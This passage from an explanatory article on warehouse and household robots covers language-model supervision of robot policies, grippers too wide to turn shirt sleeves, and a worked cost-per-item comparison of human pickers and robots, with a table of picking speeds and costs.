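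Language models could also help with unfamiliar jobs by supervising a robot policy and rejecting actions that look likely to fail. Anthropic found that even the best supervisors made a robot policy slightly worse on tasks it could already do, but they improved its results on tasks it couldn't do alone. Supervision by earlier models had removed most of the policy's value.

Some obstacles are clearly physical, though. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt's sleeves the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside them, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. More training can't fix that, although a new gripper might. But Holson's mistake about force sensing, which he described to Scientific American, is a reason not to assume that every such problem is physical.

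Cost depends on both the model and the hardware. Ignoring the cost of damaged goods,

cost per item = (hourly cost of the robot + hourly cost of human help) ÷ items per hour

Suppose a picking robot costs $125,000 including installation and lasts 25,000 working hours, which comes to $5 an hour, and a worker costs $25 an hour. Each time the robot needs help, it takes one minute of a worker's time. The speeds below are from PhAIL.

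| Who or what does the picking | Items per hour | Help needed | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | – | 1.9 cents |
| Robot at π0.5's speed | 64 | Every 4 minutes | 17.6 cents |
| Robot at π0.5's speed | 64 | Once a shift | 7.9 cents |
| Robot as fast as a person steering it | 330 | Every 4 minutes | 3.4 cents |
| Robot as fast as a person steering it | 330 | Once a shift | 1.5 cents |

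The robot becomes cheaper than the person only if it gets both faster and more reliable. Neither change requires new hardware, which supports the optimists, at least for simple picking. The comparison also favors the person, because it assumes a pace of one item every 2.7 seconds, which nobody keeps up all day. At half that pace, the person costs 3.8 cents per item, and even the faster robot that needs help every four minutes is slightly cheaper.

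If installation doubles the total cost to $250,000, the robot's best cost figure rises from 1.5 to 3.0 cents. A large warehouse can spread the engineering cost over many identical robots, while a small factory with one robot has to pay for all of it. Frequent product changes add to these costs. Nine hours of demonstrations for each new product would be cheap, but the factory would then have to run the robot for 50 hours without a failure to show that it was 99.9% reliable.
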